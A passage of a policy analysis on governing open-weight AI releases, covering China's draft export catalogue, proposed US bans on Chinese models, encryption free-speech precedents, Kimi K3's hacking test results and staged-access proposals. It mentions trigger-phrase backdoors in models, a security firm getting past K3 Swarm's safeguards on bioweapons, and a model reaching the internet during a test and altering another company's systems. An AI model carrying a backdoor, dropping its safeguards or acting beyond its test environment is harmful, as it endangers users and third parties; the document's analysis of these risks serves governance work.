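The draft handles publication differently from the American rule. It would exempt technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. The controls would cover a restricted model that its developer has not yet published, but open-sourcing it would qualify for "automatic" licensing. In a statement reproduced in the technology site IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the ministry promises that such exports could go ahead essentially as soon as the company files. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports the same in English.

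The draft also distinguishes between other ways of supplying the same model abroad, much as 4E091 did.

| How the model reaches foreigners | US rule of January 2025, above 10²⁶ operations | China's draft, restricted models |
|---|---|---|
| Online use | No licence | Outside the controls |
| Weights on the developer's own servers abroad | Exception for US companies outside countries of concern, with security conditions | Licence, possibly automatic |
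| Weights sent to one foreign company | Licence, unless the company's headquarters qualify it for the exception | Licence |
| First publication of the weights | No licence | Automatic licence |
| Weights already public | No licence | Outside the controls |

China's draft would also exempt "lightweight" deployment on phones and other devices from the controls, but the ministry has not said how small a model must be to qualify. The draft would treat recipients somewhat differently by country, because the ministry promises further help with exports for joint work among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization.

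Today, requiring an automatic licence may be no more of a burden than requiring none, but it gives Chinese officials a record of each release and a chance to intervene. If they became worried about open models, they could stop granting the licence automatically. American officials working under 4E091 would have had to rewrite the exclusion first, and then probably defend the change in court.

Registration is already compulsory, even though the catalogue is only a draft. Since October 16, exporters of the listed technologies have had to register before they transfer ownership of a technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let a foreign entity take control of its owner. The ministry can add other cases, and exporters must also register exports that were already under way. Registration is separate from a licence. ChinaTalk found no precedent for it in earlier revisions of the catalogue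 and thinks Beijing is collecting data before deciding what to license.

The list of cases does not include open-source release, but the form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant to cover it. The first known registrations support this reading. On October 22, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. That took six days at most. Two days before the announcement, ChinaTalk had counted no DeepSeek model above 2 trillion parameters, so the company may have registered because of the top-ten test or to be safe. Two quick registrations by well-known companies, announced by state media, do not show how officials would treat a model that alarmed them.

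The consultation closed on November 15, and the ministries do not appear to have issued final rules by early December. ChinaTalk points out that a model published before the catalogue takes effect would already be public technology and therefore exempt. This gives developers a reason to publish before then, so the rule could bring forward the releases it was meant to control.

Foreign users have little reason to worry about the weights they already have, but they could lose access to future releases. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) raises the concern that Indian businesses using DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models cannot be sure about future releases or the terms for using them. A company that built its products on Qwen could keep running its current version indefinitely, but would fall behind if Alibaba could not release the next one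 abroad.

### Bans on using foreign models at home

Export controls keep a country's technology from foreign users. Proposals in Washington would apply the same idea to domestic users by keeping American companies from using Chinese models. These proposals vary a good deal in how much they would achieve.

The Commerce Department's trade blacklist, the Entity List, would probably do the least to stop people using published models, because it restricts what others may send to a listed company. Listing Moonshot could cut off its access to chips and software, but would not by itself stop an American from downloading its Kimi K3 model. Sanctions could reach further by forbidding business with the developer, though downloading a free file involves no payment. The main US sanctions law also exempts "informational materials", and lawyers would dispute whether weights qualify.

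Restrictions on cloud companies would have more effect. Few businesses own enough hardware to run a model with 2 trillion parameters, so most depend on somebody else to host it. The proposed rule making American hosts liable for security breaches might persuade them to drop Chinese models without a formal ban. But a host that only stopped dealing with the Chinese developer could still offer weights it had already downloaded.

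The security case for some restriction is serious. A developer could train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears in its input, and then write flawed code or leak information. ProjectDiscovery's experiment with one of Alibaba's models showed that planting a backdoor is cheap, and ordinary testing could easily miss one that almost never activates. A bank that used such a model to write its software might not discover the problem until an attacker exploited it. Dependence is a separate worry, because if American companies build on Chinese models and Beijing later refuses export licences for new ones, those companies will have to switch under pressure.

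Dario Amodei objects that attackers are rarely legitimate American businesses, and this is a very strong argument against a ban meant to prevent misuse. A criminal can download the weights from a foreign site and run them on rented or stolen computers, while companies that obey the ban lose a cheap tool and, in some cases, a means of defence.

The objection has much less force against the worry about backdoors. Legitimate businesses would be the victims of a backdoor, so a rule for them would at least apply to the right people. But this worry would justify something much narrower than a general ban, such as security checks for models used in power stations, banks or government offices. Those checks should apply to American models too, since a third party can tamper with any published model.

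A country rule must also define when a modified model stops being foreign. Suppose an American start-up fine-tunes Qwen with 1 percent of the original compute and sells the result under its own name. If the United States borrowed the EU's threshold of a third of the original compute to decide nationality, the start-up's model would still count as Chinese, as would many other American products. If the threshold were much lower, a little extra training would be enough to make a model count as American without removing a backdoor.

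Running published weights on American computers does not in itself send data to China, but using a developer's own app or online service may, so a sensible rule would treat these cases differently. Officials could use the disclosure requirement they were considering in November to learn where Chinese models are in use and which of those uses matter. The requirement would be much less burdensome than a ban, but it would do nothing about users who have a reason to hide.

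### Licensing publication as a limit on speech

An American export control that required a licence to publish weights abroad would in effect require one to publish them at home, because a developer cannot publish a file on the open internet for Americans alone. Controls on private transfers do not have this problem. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which require the government's permission before someone may speak.

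The closest precedents come from disputes over encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it, but the government told him he needed an export licence. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), two of three judges on a federal appeals panel ruled for him. They held that source code, the form in which programmers write and read software, can be protected expression. They found the licensing system unconstitutional because it gave officials too much discretion, set no firm deadline for their decisions and provided no effective court review.

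The appeals court's opinion in *Bernstein* is not binding, though other judges can still find its reasoning persuasive. The court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case with more judges, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a stronger precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. A different federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that the government may also consider what the code does when it runs. To justify a restriction, officials would have to show that the harm is real and that the restriction would directly reduce it. The court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the encryption rules met that standard.

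The government's argument remains in today's export regulations. A note reproduced by the Bureau of Industry and Security states that encryption software is controlled for its "functional capacity" and not for any "informational value". The argument is stronger for weights than it was for Snuffle, because a programmer can learn how an algorithm works by reading source code, but nobody can learn how to do anything by reading hundreds of billions of numbers. However, researchers do learn from studying weights. Neither case decided whether weights are speech.

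If courts applied the *Junger* standard to weights, test results would become legal evidence. The government could defend restricting a model much more easily if adversarial fine-tuning had shown that the model helps novices make biological weapons than if its training had merely exceeded 10²⁶ operations. Marginal risk would also matter, because blocking an American model would hardly reduce the danger if an equally capable Chinese one were already available.

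*Bernstein* suggests that if weights were protected as speech, a licensing system would need clear criteria, a short deadline and quick access to a judge. A worldwide licence requirement with a presumption of denial, like the one in 4E091, would be very hard to defend if officials applied it to publication. The FRONTIER Act's time-limited orders would be easier to defend, particularly since the government would have to justify them at a hearing.

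After the encryption cases, the government relaxed its rules, and from January 2000 people could publish encryption source code without a licence if they told the government where to find it. A similar notice requirement for frontier weights would probably survive a legal challenge more easily than a licensing requirement, but notice on the day of release would come too late to stop the release. Congress could require notice a month in advance, which would give officials time to test the model and ask a judge to block its release. But the developer would be unable to publish the weights during that month, and could reasonably argue that the waiting period was itself a prior restraint.

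## Where the three rules give different answers

Kimi K3, the Chinese model behind the Washington dispute of July 2026, is large enough to fall into a strict tier, scores well below frontier models at hacking, and comes from a country that worries American officials. Rules that depend on different facts about the model can therefore contradict each other. Better tests would remove some of these contradictions, but others would remain because people want the rules to do different things.

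### The case of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI offered K3 online from July 16 and published the weights on July 27. The model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, with 104 billion active per token, but omits the number of training tokens. K3's training compute can still be roughly bounded with the 6ND formula, which multiplies six by the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens. K3 would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after 16 trillion tokens. That is about a third of what Thinking Machines used for the smaller Inkling, so K3 is almost certainly above the threshold. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take 160 trillion tokens. According to ChinaTalk, the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, equivalent to 32 trillion tokens for a model with K3's active parameters.

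That total may be incomplete. Stan (2026) reported in *White House*, an article on The Next Web, that a White House official accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and distilling American models to build K3. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. If the official is right about distillation, and text from one closed model accounted for more than a tenth of the training operations, the rescinded American export rule would have added that model's training compute to K3's, which might have put K3 over 10²⁶.

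On ordinary work, K3 is close to the best closed models. According to its model card, it scored 67.5 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, compared with 70.0 for Claude Fable 5 and 73.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It is much further behind at hacking. In a joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), published four days before the weights, it scored 32 percent on ExploitBench. GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent and the leading US models 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder. (GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4 percent in CAISI's own earlier assessment, so differences of a few points mean little.) K3 did not reach arbitrary code execution, the stage at which an attacker can run any program on the target, in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models reached it in 20 on average.

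K3 did better on the simulated corporate network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models had done so in six or seven out of ten. At K3's success rate, an attacker with 20 independent tries has an 88 percent chance of at least one success. However, the evaluators gave the model its first foothold in the network, and there were no defenders. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found K3 substantially more reliable over long attacks than the open models it had tested before, although in vulnerability research K3 did not prove that its findings had a security impact.

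The biological evidence is harder to interpret. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* reports that in July the security company Mindgard got around the safety rules of a version called K3 Swarm, which then discussed biological weapons and offered ideas of its own. Mindgard did not establish whether the information would work, so its test shows that the safeguards were weak but not how much K3 would help someone trying to build a weapon.

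K3's licence is a commercial form of recipient restriction. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes a clause requiring companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if they and their affiliates take in more than $20 million over 12 months. According to the newsletter Interconnected, almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds this figure. Internal use is exempt from this condition, as TechInformed notes, so it would affect Microsoft but not a small criminal group running K3 on its own computers.

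### Two models to compare it with

Inkling is American and somewhat smaller. It has 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, and was trained on 45 trillion tokens (Thinking Machines, *Inkling*, 2026). These figures imply training compute of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the EU threshold. Outside testers and the company's fine-tuning study found no material increase in risk over existing open models.

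The third model is hypothetical. An American start-up trains a model with 3 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens, many of them about biology. Training takes 9 × 10²² FLOP, which is below even the EU's lower threshold. Suppose that thorough tests would show the model greatly helping novices to plan a biological attack, and that no public model helps them nearly as much. A specialised model can be this small because it doesn't have to be good at much else.

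The table applies each rule in a strict form to make the disagreements easier to see. In practice, tiers mostly trigger duties or licences, and country rules have exceptions. The evidence rule permits a release unless it would materially add to the risk from existing open models. The country rule lets American companies use only American models and lets American developers send weights only to companies from the United States and close allies.

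| | Kimi K3 | Inkling | Small biology model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | China | United States | United States |
| Training compute | Probably 1 to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 9 × 10²² FLOP |
| Tier: nothing above 10²⁵ FLOP | Stop | Stop, narrowly | Publish |
| Tier: nothing from 2 trillion parameters up | Stop | Publish | Publish |
| Evidence at release | Unsettled: better than GLM-5.2 at hacking, biology unclear | Publish | Stop |
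| Country rule: a bank in Ohio | Refuse | Supply | Supply |
| Country rule: a hospital in Brazil | Beyond US control | Refuse | Refuse |

No two rules give the same answers for all three models. The worst result is in the last column, where both tiers allow the release of the one model that everybody would want withheld.

### Compute and danger come apart

The strict compute tier blocks Inkling's release because its training compute is 11 percent over the threshold. If Thinking Machines had stopped training at 40 trillion tokens, Inkling would have used 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and passed, with nearly the same abilities.

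Counting parameters does not fix this, because models of the same size can perform differently. *JFinBench* (2026), a test of Japanese financial knowledge, compared nine open-weight models and found a correlation of 0.82 between total size and score, so size accounts for about two-thirds of the variation, which is fairly good for a proxy. But Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot built by training K3 further, scored 3.5 points higher than K3 even though both have 2.8 trillion parameters.

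The same successor may also be less dangerous. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training material and practice environments for K3.1 Pro while keeping its general coding skills. If that worked, the newer model is better at finance and worse at hacking than K3, but a size tier treats the two alike and gives Moonshot no reward for the effort.

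The people who set a compute tier and the people who run tests both want to prevent misuse. They disagree about Inkling only because the tier uses compute as an easily measured proxy for danger. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends using compute only to trigger closer scrutiny. If regulators use it that way, the testers clear Inkling.

The small biology model falls below the compute line, so it is never evaluated. Testing every small model would catch it. To use invented figures, suppose developers publish 10,000 small models a year, one of them is dangerous, and a full biological evaluation costs $100,000. Testing them all would cost $1 billion. A first check of each model's training data and basic biological knowledge might cost $100 and flag 1 percent of them. Checking all 10,000 and fully testing the 100 flagged models would cost $11 million. The saving is worthwhile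 only if the first check rarely misses a dangerous model, but the example suggests that better and cheaper tests could largely close the gap below the compute line.

### A model whose equals are already public

On the joint assessment's evidence, K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, the strongest open model in June, so publishing K3's weights increased the hacking ability available from open models. By September, GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, which K3 had failed to do in all 41 tasks. A reviewer judging marginal risk would probably have hesitated over K3's hacking ability in July but approved the same weights in September.

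An absolute tier gives the same answer in both months. For example, a rule against publishing any model that can complete the simulated network attack unaided would keep K3 closed, because K3 did it once. The number of equally capable models available elsewhere would make no difference.

Some of this disagreement is about measurement, since average scores are a crude way to decide whether other models are as capable as a new one. Suppose two models each solve 30 out of 100 hacking challenges. If they solve the same 30, the second adds nothing for an attacker who already has the first. If their successes are independent, an attacker with both can solve about 51. Testers could settle this by publishing results for each task, or at least giving them to the government, so reviewers could count the tasks only the new model solves.

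The result also depends on which models a release is compared with. Moonshot says of K3.1 Pro that it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Read literally, that frontier includes closed models. Moonshot could then publish a model as good at hacking as the best closed one and still meet that aim, even though the release would make a new ability available to everyone. Thinking Machines used a stricter standard for Inkling, comparing it with models that people could already download.

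Even perfect measurements would not end the argument. Someone who judges marginal risk wants to know what difference this release makes, while someone who supports an absolute tier wants to limit how much dangerous capability is in circulation and worries that each release raises the baseline for judging the next. Both are trying to prevent misuse and can accept every test result, but they disagree about what a release rule should achieve, even when preserving a national lead is not at issue.

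At first, both rules block the release of the small biology model. If a careless developer somewhere then publishes an equally capable model, the marginal risk falls to almost nothing, so the marginal-risk rule allows the American start-up to publish too. The absolute tier still forbids release. In most cases that ban achieves little, because attackers can use the other model. It achieves more if hosting sites have taken that model down and copies have become hard to find, since a second official release would make the same capability easy to obtain again.

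### Harmless abroad, dangerous at home

The country rule in the table would deny Inkling's weights to a Brazilian hospital but let any company in Ohio have the biology model. If the rule is meant to prevent misuse, both results are wrong.

Better information about recipients would help prevent misuse, because a hospital's security and the buyer's reasons for wanting a biology model predict misuse much better than an address does. But many supporters of country rules also want to keep a national lead, and better vetting doesn't serve that aim. For them, Inkling's usefulness is the reason to withhold it from a rival, even if it passes a biology test. If perfect tests showed the model to be harmless, an official who fears misuse would lift the restriction, but one protecting a lead would keep it, and might tighten it if the model also turned out to be very useful.

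China's draft export catalogue has both aims. ChinaTalk sorts its AI entries by whether they mainly protect intellectual property or state security, putting controls on frontier models in the first group and controls on cyber capabilities in the second. It adds that Xi Jinping does not treat these as separate justifications, quoting a 2020 speech in which he tied intellectual property protection to national security. Yang (2026), in *China weighs stricter AI and chip export curbs*, linked the plans in July to competition with the United States and reported that they would also cover foreign takeovers of advanced technology start-ups. Blocking a takeover keeps skills and ownership in the country but does little to prevent misuse of a published model.

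The American case against K3 is mixed in a similar way. If Moonshot used banned chips or copied American models, that is a good reason to enforce chip controls and a possible reason to punish the company, but it doesn't show whether a bank in Ohio can safely run the model. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a *New York Times* report that the White House preferred banning particular models on national security grounds to banning all Chinese ones. If officials chose models individually, they could use test results. K3 was far behind leading Western models at hacking, according to the article, so a ban on it would have needed another justification, such as the risk of a backdoor.

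K3's licence makes a hosting ban more effective at slowing a competitor than at preventing misuse. Large American hosts need an agreement with Moonshot before they can sell access to K3, so banning them from hosting it could reduce Moonshot's revenue and slow the company down. The ban would hardly affect misusers, because on the day the weights appeared, Willison found seven providers already offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, and anyone with enough hardware could download the 1.56-terabyte file.

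The two countries' models are also hard to separate. Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 in Inkling's final training phase, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). A ban on American companies using Chinese models could have made it harder to build Inkling, one of the American open models that are supposed to replace them.

One can reasonably argue that keeping a lead is itself a way to prevent harm. Dario Amodei's greatest fear is an authoritarian government with the strongest AI, and on that view a rival's army is the misuser that matters most. But the two aims require different evidence. Officials should look at biology tests if they want to stop an amateur with a virus, but to slow a rival's army they need to know whether the model would help with planning, logistics or weapons design, and whether that army already has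 something as good. If a government doesn't say which aim it has, its rule is almost impossible to evaluate, because anyone can dismiss any test result as irrelevant to the aim.

### Fewer recipients, fewer testers

The evidence about K3 was thinnest before its weights were published, when it would have been most useful. Evaluators relied on Moonshot's hosted version and, according to the joint assessment, ran only a selection of tests because of the hosting arrangements. The assessment's estimate of K3's overall hacking ability uses only ExploitBench, while its estimates for the other models use more tasks from several areas. K3's 41 failures to reach code execution are also compatible with a true success rate of up to 7 percent. UK AISI planned to test K3 on the same basis as other open models once the weights were public, too late for the results to affect the decision to release them.

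Strict limits on recipients would make such gaps normal. Suppose each independent tester has a 10 percent chance of finding a dangerous ability. Four testers would have a 34 percent chance of finding it and 40 would have a 98 percent chance, provided they try different things. But if each also has a 0.5 percent chance per year of leaking the weights, the yearly chance of a leak rises from 2 percent with four testers to 18 percent with 40. The developer therefore seems to have to trade knowledge of the model's abilities against control of its weights.

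Testers don't need the weights for a year, which makes the choice less stark. If 40 testers held them for one month, the chance of a leak would be under 2 percent. It would be even lower if they worked on the developer's machines, with permission to fine-tune the model and examine its internals. The conflict is therefore mainly about measurement, though giving testers better access would do more to resolve it than improving the tests.

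Restricting recipients conflicts with gathering evaluation evidence when a government shuts out testers because they are foreign. Britain's AISI is foreign to both Moonshot and Thinking Machines, and it has more experience of testing open models for hacking ability than almost anyone. China's draft treats public release more leniently than a private transfer to one foreign company. If officials apply the stricter treatment to evaluators, a Chinese developer that wants British testers to examine its weights before publication will face more paperwork than one that publishes them untested. The rule would then discourage the one kind of transfer that could show whether public release is a mistake. Beijing may still prefer that if it worries more about foreign specialists studying the model early than about later misuse.

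### Who pays for each mistake

The most common error under a compute tier is restricting harmless models, and this will happen more often as compute gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. If each needed a $1 million evaluation, the total cost would be roughly $100 million to $300 million. Developers would pay it first and pass some of it on to customers. If the tier forbade publication outright, researchers and small companies would also lose models they could have adapted.

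The tier's rarer mistake, letting a dangerous model through, is far more costly. Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of the expected deaths from freely available models that help amateurs make biological weapons corresponds to a loss of at least $100 billion a year. On that estimate, even a 0.3 percent chance of letting one such model through would carry an expected loss as large as the cost of evaluating all 306 large models. The public would bear that loss, including people in countries that had no say in the rule.

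When an evidence rule that permits release by default fails, it is usually because it cleared a model whose dangers appeared later, after somebody found a better way to use it. By then the developer has had most of the benefit of the release, and the victims may never be able to show which model the attacker used. If developers have to prove safety first, the typical mistake is blocking a model that would have been safe to release, which harms small developers and their users the most.

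Country rules mostly harm honest users. Fortune (2026) reports that the coding company Cursor used a Kimi model to help build its programming agent, and that DoorDash gives "lower-level work" to Kimi K2.6. How much such companies would lose from a ban depends on what they could switch to. K3 costs $15 per million output tokens, GLM-5.2 $4.40 and DeepSeek V4 $0.87. A ban on K3 alone would therefore send many users to a cheaper Chinese model, while a ban on all three would leave them with fewer cheap options. Cyber defenders would lose as well. Thinking Machines notes that the winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws.

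People harmed by a wrongly blocked release usually know it. Moonshot's lawyers, a cloud company that loses a product and a hospital that is refused access can all complain to officials the same week. The people whom a wrongly published model will hurt have no lobbyists, and nobody can yet identify them. Regulators will therefore hear much more about false alarms than about dangerous models they missed, and should not use the number of complaints to judge which mistake they make more often.

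## Combining the three in one regime

Most serious proposals use the three rules in sequence. A quick tier test picks out the few models that need scrutiny, evaluation estimates how much harm each could do, and the result determines who may have the weights and when access widens. This avoids the worst errors of using any one rule alone. Inkling is tested because of its training compute and passes, so its weights can be released publicly. Kimi K3 adds some hacking ability, so defenders get its weights first. The small biology model is tested only because a quick check of its training data flags it, and its developer then has to withhold the weights.

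### Why the order matters

If evaluation came first, testers would have to work through thousands of harmless models to find a dangerous one. If officials chose recipients first, they would have to judge applicants by country or reputation without knowing what harm the model could do, and they might exclude foreign testers who could help them find out.

The US testing framework of August 2026 gets the order wrong. Officials first ask whether a developer will publish a model's weights, and if so, they exempt the model from testing. Tech Policy Press gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. Because the testing company had misconfigured the environment, the model reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of a later version, Muse Spark 1.2, which would put it outside the framework.

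Tech Brew suggests that the exemption probably exists because anyone can strip the safeguards from downloaded weights, which would make a review largely ineffective. But a review that tests what the model can do without safeguards still gives officials the information they need. Oktenli defends the exemption in *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* by arguing that weights in a repository cannot act and that the government should concentrate on agents connected to passwords, browsers and live networks. But anyone who downloads the weights can build such an agent. Oktenli also wants capability to trigger scrutiny without a "federal gate" for every open model. A tier test satisfies that, since nearly all open models would pass it without further review.

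Outside testers are an exception to the sequence because they need access before there are any results. They can work on the developer's machines. The tier test should also be done early, using an estimate of training compute, so that testers can plan their work before training ends.

The final step cannot follow a fixed formula. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a mathematical model to compare four policies: lasting controlled access, early access for defenders followed by publication, immediate publication with safeguards, and immediate publication with almost none. Each policy was best under some of the 2,048 combinations of assumptions tested. Immediate publication with safeguards was best in 44 percent of them and early access for defenders in 31 percent. These figures aren't probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range of assumptions. Controlled access was best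 in 8 percent of combinations under the narrowest range and 32 percent under the widest. Two equally capable AI models can therefore require different access policies, depending on who could misuse them and how quickly defenders can respond.

### Four proposals compared

Four proposals fill in the same sequence differently. Tse and colleagues wrote theirs as guidance for developers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) sorts models into three tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier work. *Beyond the Binary*, published in February 2026 with a text dated the previous July, would make openness proportional to demonstrated safety. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from October, would give American labs protection from antitrust law so that they could cooperate on security, and in return the labs would regularly publish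 the weights of capable models.

| Proposal | What triggers review | Evidence | Who decides | Access that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tse and colleagues | Dangerous abilities near the frontier | Tests of modified copies, comparison with existing models, and a judgement of society's defences | The developer | Full release, restricted or staged release, or suspension |
| Toh and Jain | The highest of four ratings | Tests of dangerous abilities, and whether safeguards survive fine-tuning | An independent evaluation body | Open weights in the lowest tier, open or gated in the middle, none public at the top |
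| *Beyond the Binary* | Capability above a safety threshold | A documented case that release is safe | Developers, using thresholds from AI safety institutes | Open release, downloads for verified researchers, use without the weights, or no release |
| Manhattan Institute | A lab's claim to antitrust protection | An independent risk evaluation | Independent evaluators | Public weights on a predictable schedule, if the model passes |

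Toh and Jain have the best answer to the small biology model. They rate each system from 1 to 3 on capability, autonomy, the consequences of error in its field, and its purpose and safety record, and assign it to the highest tier that any rating indicates:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

A small model for biological design would have a low capability rating but a high rating for its field, so it would be placed in a high tier. But combining the ratings also increases false alarms. If each of the four ratings wrongly places 5 percent of harmless models too high, and the errors are independent, the combined rule wrongly places 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent, too high.

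The autonomy rating fits open weights poorly. It comes from a five-level scale, ranging from systems that only answer prompts to systems that can acquire resources or change their own deployment. A developer who publishes weights does not control how autonomous the resulting systems are, because users can connect the model to whatever tools they like. The rating would have to assume the most autonomous system anyone could build with the model.

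Tse and colleagues base the amount of testing on how an open model compares with the best closed models. An open model that surpasses them gets the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, one that equals them gets standardised tests, and one far behind gets a simplified evaluation. This looks too lenient for models that equal the best closed ones. The first open model to do so should also get an outside audit, because it gives everyone abilities that companies had until then kept under supervision.

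Tse and colleagues judge the risk on four dimensions: the deployment environment (where and under what oversight people will run the model), the threat source (who or what could cause harm), the enabling capability (what a well-resourced user could get out of the weights by fine-tuning them) and societal resilience (how well society could withstand the harm). They consider a release unacceptable when the first three together exceed resilience. They give no numbers or weightings, so two honest developers could easily disagree about the same model. But including resilience is a strength, because it lets a model qualify for release when defences improve, even if the model has not changed.

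The result places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even for maliciously modified versions, and the developer may publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer can widen access in stages, host the model or give the weights to approved users. In the red zone, the model has exceeded the threshold for a specific danger, such as biological weapons, and the developer suspends the release and re-evaluates the model. If a published model is later found to belong in the red zone, only defences outside the model remain. The framework leaves out loss of human control, because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

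Toh and Jain are stricter about safeguards. If testers show that a system's safeguards can be removed, it gets the narrowest access its tier permits, or moves up a tier until there is better evidence. Since fine-tuning can remove almost any known safeguard, a regulator who read this literally would restrict nearly every capable open model. It would be better to assess how dangerous a model is without its safeguards.

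*Beyond the Binary* recommends a safety case, a method the UK AI Security Institute has worked on. The developer makes precise claims about safety, presents evidence and explains how the evidence supports the claims. For an open release, one claim might be that no attacker with less than $1 million could make the model better at biology than existing open models. Reviewers could challenge that claim directly, which is harder to do with a general assurance that the model is safe.

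The proposals also differ on who should decide. Tse and colleagues leave the decision to the developer, although Z.ai, which helped write the framework, benefits from publishing its models. Toh and Jain prefer a national AI safety institute or similar body, with an international organisation setting common standards. In *Beyond the Binary*, safety institutes would set the thresholds, but developers would run the release process.

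The Manhattan Institute's plan starts from market share. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5 percent for American ones. To win users back, an American lab has to publish a model that is better than the Chinese ones and still safe enough to release. The institute admits that the range of suitable models is narrow, and the lag between closed and open models shows why. A lab that releases a closed model's weights eight months after launch will often offer abilities that people can already download, while releasing them after two months may give attackers something new. The plan is most promising if labs can make a model more useful without making it more dangerous, as Moonshot tried to do with K3.1 Pro.

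Critics also doubt that the labs need the protection. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the labs' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Just Security, however, describes company lawyers who hesitate to let researchers contact rivals about security problems because the law is unclear. If Hanley and Rao are right, the trade has a practical problem as well as a political one, because labs that do not need protection have little reason to publish weights in exchange for it.

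### One model from classification to review

Suppose an American developer plans a model called Heron with 120 billion active parameters and 60 trillion training tokens. By the 6ND formula, training will take 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The procedure below combines the most useful parts of the proposals, and its dates are hypothetical.

| Date in 2027 | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| January 11 | Classification | Heron's expected compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, so the developer notifies the regulator and books outside testers |
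| February 1 to March 26 | Training | The developer records which attackers it is worried about and which results would be alarming |
| April 5 to May 7 | Evaluation | Testers measure Heron and fine-tuned copies of it, on the developer's machines |
| May 17 | Decision | The reviewer restricts access until August 16 |
| May 17 to August 16 | Restricted access | 80 software maintainers and security teams use Heron online, and the public gets monitored access from June 14 |
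| August 16 | Review | The reviewer allows publication, renews the restriction once, or orders a hold because of a new danger |
| November 15 | End of any renewal | The developer may publish unless tests have found a new danger |

In April the testers find no added danger in biology. The developer filtered the training data, and even fine-tuned copies do no better than existing open models. At hacking, however, a fine-tuned Heron performs about as well as a closed model that came out on March 1, and it solves 20 of 100 challenges that no public open model can solve. Software makers can fix many of the flaws Heron would find, so a short head start for defenders is worth trying.

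The reviewer must also say in May what the head start should achieve. Commey recommends concrete milestones, such as tested patches, protected systems and help for organisations that could not otherwise install fixes. For Heron, the reviewer might require the maintainers to check 500 widely used programs and release patches for the serious flaws. Commey also lists events that should reopen a decision early, including new foreign weights, a large fall in running costs and a failure to deliver promised protections.

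The developer may publish Heron if an equally capable open model has appeared by August 16, because keeping Heron closed would then achieve almost nothing. It may also publish if the maintainers have met the milestones. Otherwise, the reviewer can renew the restriction until November 15 if there is a realistic plan for finishing the work.

A continued hold needs a different kind of finding. Suppose that in July testers use a newly available dataset to restore the biological knowledge that the developer had filtered out, and a trial shows that Heron now helps novices more than any public model does. Patching software would not reduce that risk, so the reviewer would suspend the release, publish the condition for reopening it, such as much wider screening of DNA orders, and re-examine the case every six months.

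### What the lag leaves to gain

If open models keep trailing closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, another open model as good as Heron should appear between July 1 and October 1. A hold starting on May 17 would then delay free access by between six weeks and four and a half months, even if the reviewer maintained it for longer. The seven weeks between the end of training and the decision have already used up part of the developer's lead.

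The gain from extending a restriction shrinks quickly. Suppose a rival takes three months to appear on average, with the same chance of appearing each week until it does. In May, the first three months of restriction can be expected to give an average delay of 1.9 months. A second three months would add only 0.7, because there is a 63 percent chance that the rival will have appeared by August. If it hasn't, the expected delay from another three months is again 1.9 months, so the reviewer should decide on a renewal in August rather than commit to six months in May.

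Delay helps only if defenders use it. Commey gives a formula for the chance that they put protection in place before attackers obtain an equivalent model and before the public release:

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

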